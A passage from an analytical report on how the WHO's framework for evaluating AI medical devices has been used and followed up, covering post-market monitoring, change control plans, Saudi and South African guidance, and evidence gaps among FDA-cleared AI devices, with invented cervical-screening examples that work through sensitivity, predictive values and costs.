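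The WHO lets manufacturers choose the exact figures that trigger each response. The IMDRF draft likewise suggests fixing thresholds in advance, such as a sustained decline in a safety-critical measure or a wide gap between groups of patients, but gives no numbers. The lack of set figures may do more harm here than before approval, when a regulator can at least refuse a product with a weak target. After approval, the company that chooses the thresholds also loses money if its product crosses them.

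### Studies after approval

Surveillance can reveal possible problems, but some questions need a study. The WHO provides a table, modelled on the European Union's template, for planning this post-market clinical follow-up. In the European version, the manufacturer lists each planned activity with its aim, the reasons for choosing it, its known limitations and a timetable. For the cervical device, one row might describe a two-year study of sensitivity in women with HIV, if the original trial included too few of them.

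Another row might cover the women the software clears. At 2% prevalence, about three in every 1,000 of them would have precancer, so testing 500 would find only one or two cases. A useful study would need many thousands of women. The company could use HPV tests to find those at higher risk and offer biopsies only to them. This would be far cheaper than biopsying everyone but would still need a laboratory. The table is a good way to make a company write down what it doesn't know, but it doesn't make the study affordable, and a company has less reason to pay for one once it has sold its product.

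### Buying a device

The WHO adapted a British health service checklist for buyers. It starts with whether AI is the right solution to the problem, then covers the evidence for the manufacturer's claims, whether the product will work in practice and who will maintain it. The Thai experience suggests also asking what share of images the software rejected, who took the images, whether the software works without the internet and what the patient does if there is no result.

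A buyer has the most power before signing the contract. A ministry could insist on a month's trial in five of its own clinics, or make part of the payment depend on the company delivering its monitoring data. Such clauses can partly make up for a weak regulator, but someone has to write and enforce them, and a British hospital is more likely than a district health office to have the lawyers and data specialists to do that.

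### Countries that cannot do the monitoring

The WHO concedes that many low- and middle-income countries lack the regulators, data systems and staff for this work. This is a serious problem, because it wrote the framework for these countries. It mostly offers them ready-made material: the minimum standards, the follow-up table and the checklist. A small ministry can save work by copying these into its own rules or contracts, but it still needs staff and data systems to collect the data.

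Giving manufacturers the duty to monitor solves only part of the problem. The IMDRF draft points out that they are legally responsible for monitoring but may rely on clinics to gather much of the data. In a clinic with paper records and one nurse, monitoring depends on her.

The WHO's later guidance on regulation is more flexible. According to Drug Discovery Online (2023), a regulator's approach to clinical validation under this guidance depends partly on the country's resources and expertise. This is realistic, but it could leave patients least protected where other safeguards are also weakest.

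Regulators can also rely on one another's assessments. Slides from IMDRF (2026) list a playbook on such reliance, published in February 2026. Reliance could spare a small regulator from repeating a review of the technical file. It helps less after sale, because a European regulator cannot know when the pictures in a Malawian clinic have become blurred. More countries are at least joining the discussion. In September 2025 the forum's committee accepted new affiliate members (IMDRF, 2025), including Ghana, Indonesia and the Philippines, according to MedTech Europe's *Updates from the international Medical Device Regulators forum*. The forum's AI working group has one member from Kenya, two from South Africa and ten from device companies.

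The framework's recommendations are not enough on their own. A country with few staff would probably do better to start with a few monthly counts from each clinic: women screened, pictures rejected, women flagged, and flagged women whose disease a later test confirmed. A regional body could combine the counts across countries. These counts would have revealed the main problem in the Thai clinics within weeks, though they would not reveal missed cases.

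### Devices that change

Monitoring is harder still when the device keeps changing, and the WHO's framework excludes adaptive algorithms. Even with a locked algorithm, a company that finds drift will want to retrain it. If each new version needs full approval, the company may leave the old one in use for longer than it should.

Regulators' main answer is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results a new version must achieve. If the regulator approves the plan, changes within it need no new application. The cervical company might get permission to retrain its software for new phone cameras if each version reaches 90% sensitivity on images it has never processed. Extending the software to pregnant women would fall outside the plan. The IMDRF held a 60-day consultation on its own draft on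 such plans, and in March 2026 the working group expected to submit a final text that September.

A plan of this kind suits a company that releases a tested update twice a year, but it is much less suitable for a device that learns from every patient, because nobody tests each new version before it is used on the next one. Another proposal is repeated local validation, in which each hospital tests the software on its own patients before first use and again at intervals or after updates. This would catch local problems that no central study could, but it needs staff and records that many LMICs lack.

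The IMDRF draft of April 2026 partly covers both ideas. It distinguishes customisation, in which a site chooses among settings the manufacturer has validated, from localisation, which means retraining the model on the site's data. It suggests checking a new installation against local data, with a supervised trial period where the work is complex. For adaptive devices, it recommends monitoring how the model is learning as well as how it performs. The draft states that it is not comprehensive for adaptive or generative models, and that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

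The IMDRF (2026) document still appears to be a draft. Its consultation closed on 11 July 2026, and in August the IMDRF working group's page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*, continued to list it as work in progress.

A language model that drafts medical reports fits neither the WHO's definition of a locked algorithm nor that of an adaptive one, because such generative AI can give different answers to the same input without learning anything in between. Some devices also contain a general-purpose model from another company. The IMDRF draft warns that performance may deteriorate when that model changes, so a device could get worse because of an update its manufacturer did not make.

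## Who has used the framework, and what has followed it?

Among regulators, the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in Saudi Arabia, has made the clearest use of the framework. Its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) technologies* (MDS-G010, 2022) explains what a manufacturer needs to get an AI device authorised. The SFDA noted that there was no internationally agreed way to evaluate such devices clinically, so it gave manufacturers a list of minimum standards and good practice, which it described as "partially adapted from WHO".

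The SFDA didn't name the WHO document, and its reading list contains only papers from the IMDRF, South Korea's regulator and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the wording suggests that it drew on the 2021 framework. Both texts ask for nearly the same evidence of clinical impact: better outcomes for patients, a better or faster clinical process, acceptable unintended consequences and no harm. Both also say that most published studies are early, retrospective and "in silico", meaning that researchers ran the software on stored data instead of using it with patients. The framework is by far the most likely source, though the SFDA might have taken these passages from another WHO text that shares them.

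The WHO's influence seems confined to this list. The SFDA had already published *Guidance on Review and Approval of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Big Data* in April 2021, with almost the same title as the South Korean guideline in the later reading list. The risk management section of MDS-G010 draws on an American guide. Saudi Arabia would very probably have had rules for AI devices without the WHO, which supplied some of their content on clinical evidence.

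### What the Saudi regulator changed

The SFDA was more specific than the WHO about the data for testing a device. It wants a large, independent reference dataset from several medical centres, covering people who resemble the population of the target region. The manufacturer should justify the size of the dataset statistically. If the dataset supports an application for registration, it should not be public, because developers could train their models on it.

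The SFDA also wants the ratio of normal to abnormal cases to match the prevalence of the disease. This makes the predictive values realistic, but it can leave too few abnormal cases to measure sensitivity precisely. If 2% of women had cervical precancer, a dataset of 1,000 women would include only 20 with the condition. If screening software found 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The guidance allows a manufacturer to depart from a dataset requirement with enough evidence that it is unnecessary. The Stockholm mammography study, in which about 8% of the women had cancer, would need that exemption.

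The SFDA also adds example score bands. A device scoring below 0.6 is "unsuitable", one scoring from 0.61 to 0.8 needs revision, and one scoring above 0.81 can go on to clinical validation. The SFDA calls this a device-dependent example, not a rule. The bands would work poorly as a rule because they don't distinguish between sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. The table shows them applied to the invented software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used where 2% of women have precancer.

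| Measure | Result | Saudi example band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | Ready for clinical validation |
| Specificity | 90% | Ready for clinical validation |
| Positive predictive value | about 16% | Unsuitable |
| Cleared women who are healthy | about 99.8% | Ready for clinical validation |

Very few screening tests for a rare disease could reach a positive predictive value of 60%. The TB product qXR had a specificity of 74.3% in Dhaka, which met the WHO's target for TB, but under these bands the product would need revision. A reviewer who applied the bands mechanically would reject useful products.

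The bands leave out likelihood ratios, which would suit the purpose better. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of healthy people the test wrongly flags. For the invented software it is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so the software is nine times as likely to flag a woman with precancer as a woman without it. Unlike the positive predictive value, this ratio doesn't fall just because the disease is rarer. The SFDA says only that the ratio should be as large as possible.

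The Saudi version also says manufacturers should validate a device locally if they developed it and had it approved in another country. The WHO wanted independent data from somewhere else, but a company could meet that standard without collecting any data in the country where it planned to sell. Local validation is better for patients but harder on small companies. If 30 countries each asked for their own study, a company might skip the poorer ones because sales there would not cover the cost.

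The guidance doesn't specify how large a local study must be, and few local studies are likely to be trials. According to Alghuraibi (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*, the SFDA received 57 applications for clinical trials of medical devices in 2025, and 14,227 requests for marketing authorisation covering 129,752 products. These figures cover devices of all kinds, and a company could validate software on stored Saudi images without applying for a trial. Still, they suggest that imported products don't routinely go through trials in Saudi hospitals.

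The SFDA also wants studies to compare clinicians who have the device with clinicians who don't, and rejects comparisons between clinicians and the device alone. It argues that AI devices are meant to improve their users' performance, not to replace those users. The rule is a good one for software that advises a nurse, but the reasoning doesn't hold for every product. The Stockholm researchers, for example, were looking for software that could serve as an independent reader of mammograms. For such a product, the useful comparison is between two ways of organising the work, such as two radiologists per mammogram against one radiologist and the software.

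### Whether manufacturers have to comply

In *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia*, a legal analysis from a university in Qatar, Solaiman (2024) concludes that MDS-G010 is probably not binding as a whole, because it sets no penalties of its own. But some parts restate duties under Saudi Arabia's Law of Medical Devices, which does have penalties. One such duty is to tell the regulator about changes to a device, within 10 days if the change is significant.

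The part adapted from the WHO is probably among the non-binding ones. Solaiman points out that most of it is worded as what manufacturers "should" do, and that its source was also voluntary. One item is worded more strongly, with manufacturers "required" to keep monitoring a device after sale.

Companies may follow the guidance even though it carries no penalties, because they can't sell a device in Saudi Arabia without authorisation. A reviewer who finds no separate results for women or older patients can ask for them and hold up the application. Most companies would rather provide the results than argue over whether "should" makes them mandatory. It is unclear whether reviewers do ask. In 2024 Solaiman found too little information about the guidance in practice to judge its effects, and asked for future versions to state clearly whether they are binding.

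The SFDA does not seem to have published a revised version of its guidance. It has changed the title to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), but in August 2026 its website still dated the document 3 January 2023, the same date as in the first version's document number. The regulator's lists of new and updated guidance in Al Dalaan (2025), in *Regulatory Updates*, and in Alghuraibi's slides a year later do not include a revision. The newer guidance from SFDA (2025) deals with the prior question of which digital health products count as medical devices.

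### Uptake in other countries

South Africa is a weaker case. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the framework as the fifth of its nine references but doesn't tie any particular requirement to it. This could be a clerical error, since some reference numbers in the text don't match the list. For example, the number in a sentence about South Korean guidance points to a document from Singapore. Even so, a reader can't tell which requirement, if any, came from the WHO.

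Several of the expectations set by South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, would fit the WHO framework. It expects tests on independent data, separate results for different groups of patients, and evidence that a device trained abroad works equally well on South Africans. But SAHPRA credits other sources too, including the IMDRF and regulators in the United States, Europe and Britain. Its reviewers included people from two global health organisations, PATH and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and it received comments from Roche and Apple through their networks. Any of these could have suggested testing on independent data, which was not a new idea in 2025.

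South Africa also shows how far a regulator may be from being able to use the full framework. SAHPRA has not yet begun to register individual medical devices. For now it licenses the companies that make or import them, and each company lists its products when it applies. For devices in the two highest risk classes, it wants proof that the WHO has prequalified the product or that one of six trusted authorities, including the FDA and the European Union's system, has approved it. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but it makes South African patients depend heavily on what those authorities require.

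Outside these two countries, there is little public evidence that the framework has been used. There is no clear case of a developer designing a study around it, or of a health technology assessment body (which advises a health system on what is worth paying for) building it into its criteria. Some may have done so without publicizing it, since a developer has little reason to cite a voluntary WHO document when applying to a regulator with its own rules. A study or set of criteria that matches the framework wasn't necessarily based on it, because the IMDRF and others ask for many of the same things, and a careful research team would do most of them anyway.

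### The two documents of 2023

FG-AI4H's work led to two further documents on the subject in 2023. The first, a report on clinical evaluation (ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health, 2023), is meant to help clinicians and health systems, as well as developers and regulators, judge whether a particular AI system is likely to be safe and effective in their own setting. Hospital managers can use this more directly than advice on how to divide training data.

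The report's main addition is probably economic evaluation, which the group's final draft, *Clinical Evaluation of AI for Health* (2022), lists among its keywords. In an invented example of such an evaluation, the cervical software costs $2 per woman, each follow-up examination costs $30, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A clinic that screens 1,000 women calls back 116 and finds 18 of the 20 cases of precancer. It spends $2,000 on software and $3,480 on follow-up, or about $304 for each case found.

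A rival product with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 95% would halve the false alarms, from 98 to 49. The clinic would then spend $2,010 on follow-up, $1,470 less than before. It could pay up to $1.47 more per woman for the rival without spending more overall. A ministry that compared only the prices of the two products could easily buy the one that costs more overall.

The second document was the WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*. According to *WHO publishes regulatory considerations on AI for health* (2023), an article by the law firm Covington, it came out on 19 October 2023 as a resource for manufacturers, regulators and health practitioners, and is neither guidance nor policy. WHO traces it to FG-AI4H's working group on regulation, and the focus group had released its own version in September 2022. This document therefore has the link to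 FG-AI4H that people often assume for the 2021 framework.

It covers more topics than the framework but treats evidence in less depth. Its six topics, as listed in the Covington article republished on LexBlog, are transparency and documentation, risk management, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy and data protection, and engagement and collaboration. Privacy is a useful addition because a company that wants to monitor its cervical software has to store photographs of women's bodies along with their later test results, and a country needs rules for that before the monitoring starts.

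For validation, the WHO mostly referred readers to the IMDRF. Drug Discovery Online reports that the WHO recommended the IMDRF's approach to deciding how much real-world data a manufacturer should collect, with more for riskier devices. The WHO also mentioned benchmarking software then in development under an "Open Code Initiative". Shared software could make developers' results easier to compare, though someone would still have to supply test images that the developers had not seen.

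### The promised update

In the framework, the WHO promised an update in 2022–2023, but none seems to have followed. The WHO's 2023 document covers some of the same subjects, but it came from a different group and took a different form. SAHPRA was still citing the original framework in September 2025, though a regulator can cite an old edition by mistake.

The lack of an update matters most where the framework is out of date, as in its list of reporting guidelines. The 2021 text also doesn't cover software that drafts reports or answers open questions. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, has had to address such products by itself. It warns that nobody can test every answer they might give, and that developers often build them on models whose training data are secret. It applies its ordinary risk classes to these products and invites companies that can't meet a standard requirement to ask whether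 it will accept the best evidence they have.

### How far practice is from the framework's aims

Abulibdeh and colleagues offer the best recent measure of how much evidence there is for AI devices. They looked for trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the devices' names alongside terms such as "mortality". They also took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched for publications from those trials.

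Thirty-four of the devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered trial. Twelve of these trials had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a main outcome that directly concerned patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Another 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and the remaining three measured processes such as workflow.

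Most of the 34 trials were small, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity. Radiology had the widest gap between devices and trials, with 1,059 devices and three trials. In terms of the WHO's four phases, most of these products have no registered trial that could show effectiveness or durability.

The true number of tested devices is probably higher than these figures. The researchers relied on links in the FDA's summaries, and a trial that began after a device was authorised may never appear there. None of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the United States, which suggests that the method misses trials that foreign hospitals run alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary in full and did not systematically look for unregistered studies. The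 paper's abstract also describes all 34 trials as prospective, while its detailed breakdown lists four as retrospective.

Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If software only measures the size of a heart chamber on a scan, an accuracy study may be enough. The paper doesn't separate such products from those that make a diagnosis on their own. It also has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show that AI devices are worse tested than others. But even if its method missed nine out of ten outcome trials, only about 30 devices, or roughly 2%, would have had one.

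The way most AI devices reach the American market explains much of this. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which it can usually do without a prospective trial. Solaiman cites a study of AI devices cleared this way between 2019 and 2021, about a third of which relied on an older product that contained no AI. In one case, the precedent for brain CT software was software for breast MRI scans. The Saudi guidance also lets a manufacturer rely on a comparable device, although it calls for an explicit evaluation of the algorithm. Solaiman finds it unclear whether the comparable device must use AI.

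The framework had no authority in the United States, which was not its main target, so none of this means that it failed there. But FDA clearance can affect poorer countries indirectly. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe it as a passport that companies use to sell their devices abroad, and South Africa's list of trusted authorities shows how this can work. A South African official who sees that the FDA has cleared a product may reasonably assume that someone has tested it on patients like those in Durban, but most products have no registered trial to support that assumption.

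Abulibdeh and colleagues propose staged requirements that resemble the WHO's phases but set minimum study sizes. Before clearance, a company would test its device on diverse data that had already been collected. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinics. Afterwards, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 people at several centres, measuring outcomes that matter to patients.

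Minimum sizes would be harder to evade than the WHO's general standards, but these numbers are not well supported. The paper justifies 500 partly by observing that most current trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. For cervical screening, even 2,000 would be far too few. At 2% prevalence, only 40 of the women would have precancer, or 20 in each half of the trial. If 18 were treated in the clinics with the software and 14 in the clinics without it, the difference could easily be due to chance. A stroke device, tested on patients who already have symptoms, might need far fewer people. A regulator would do better to ask each company how many cases of the disease its trial will include, and how large a benefit would have to be for the trial to detect it.
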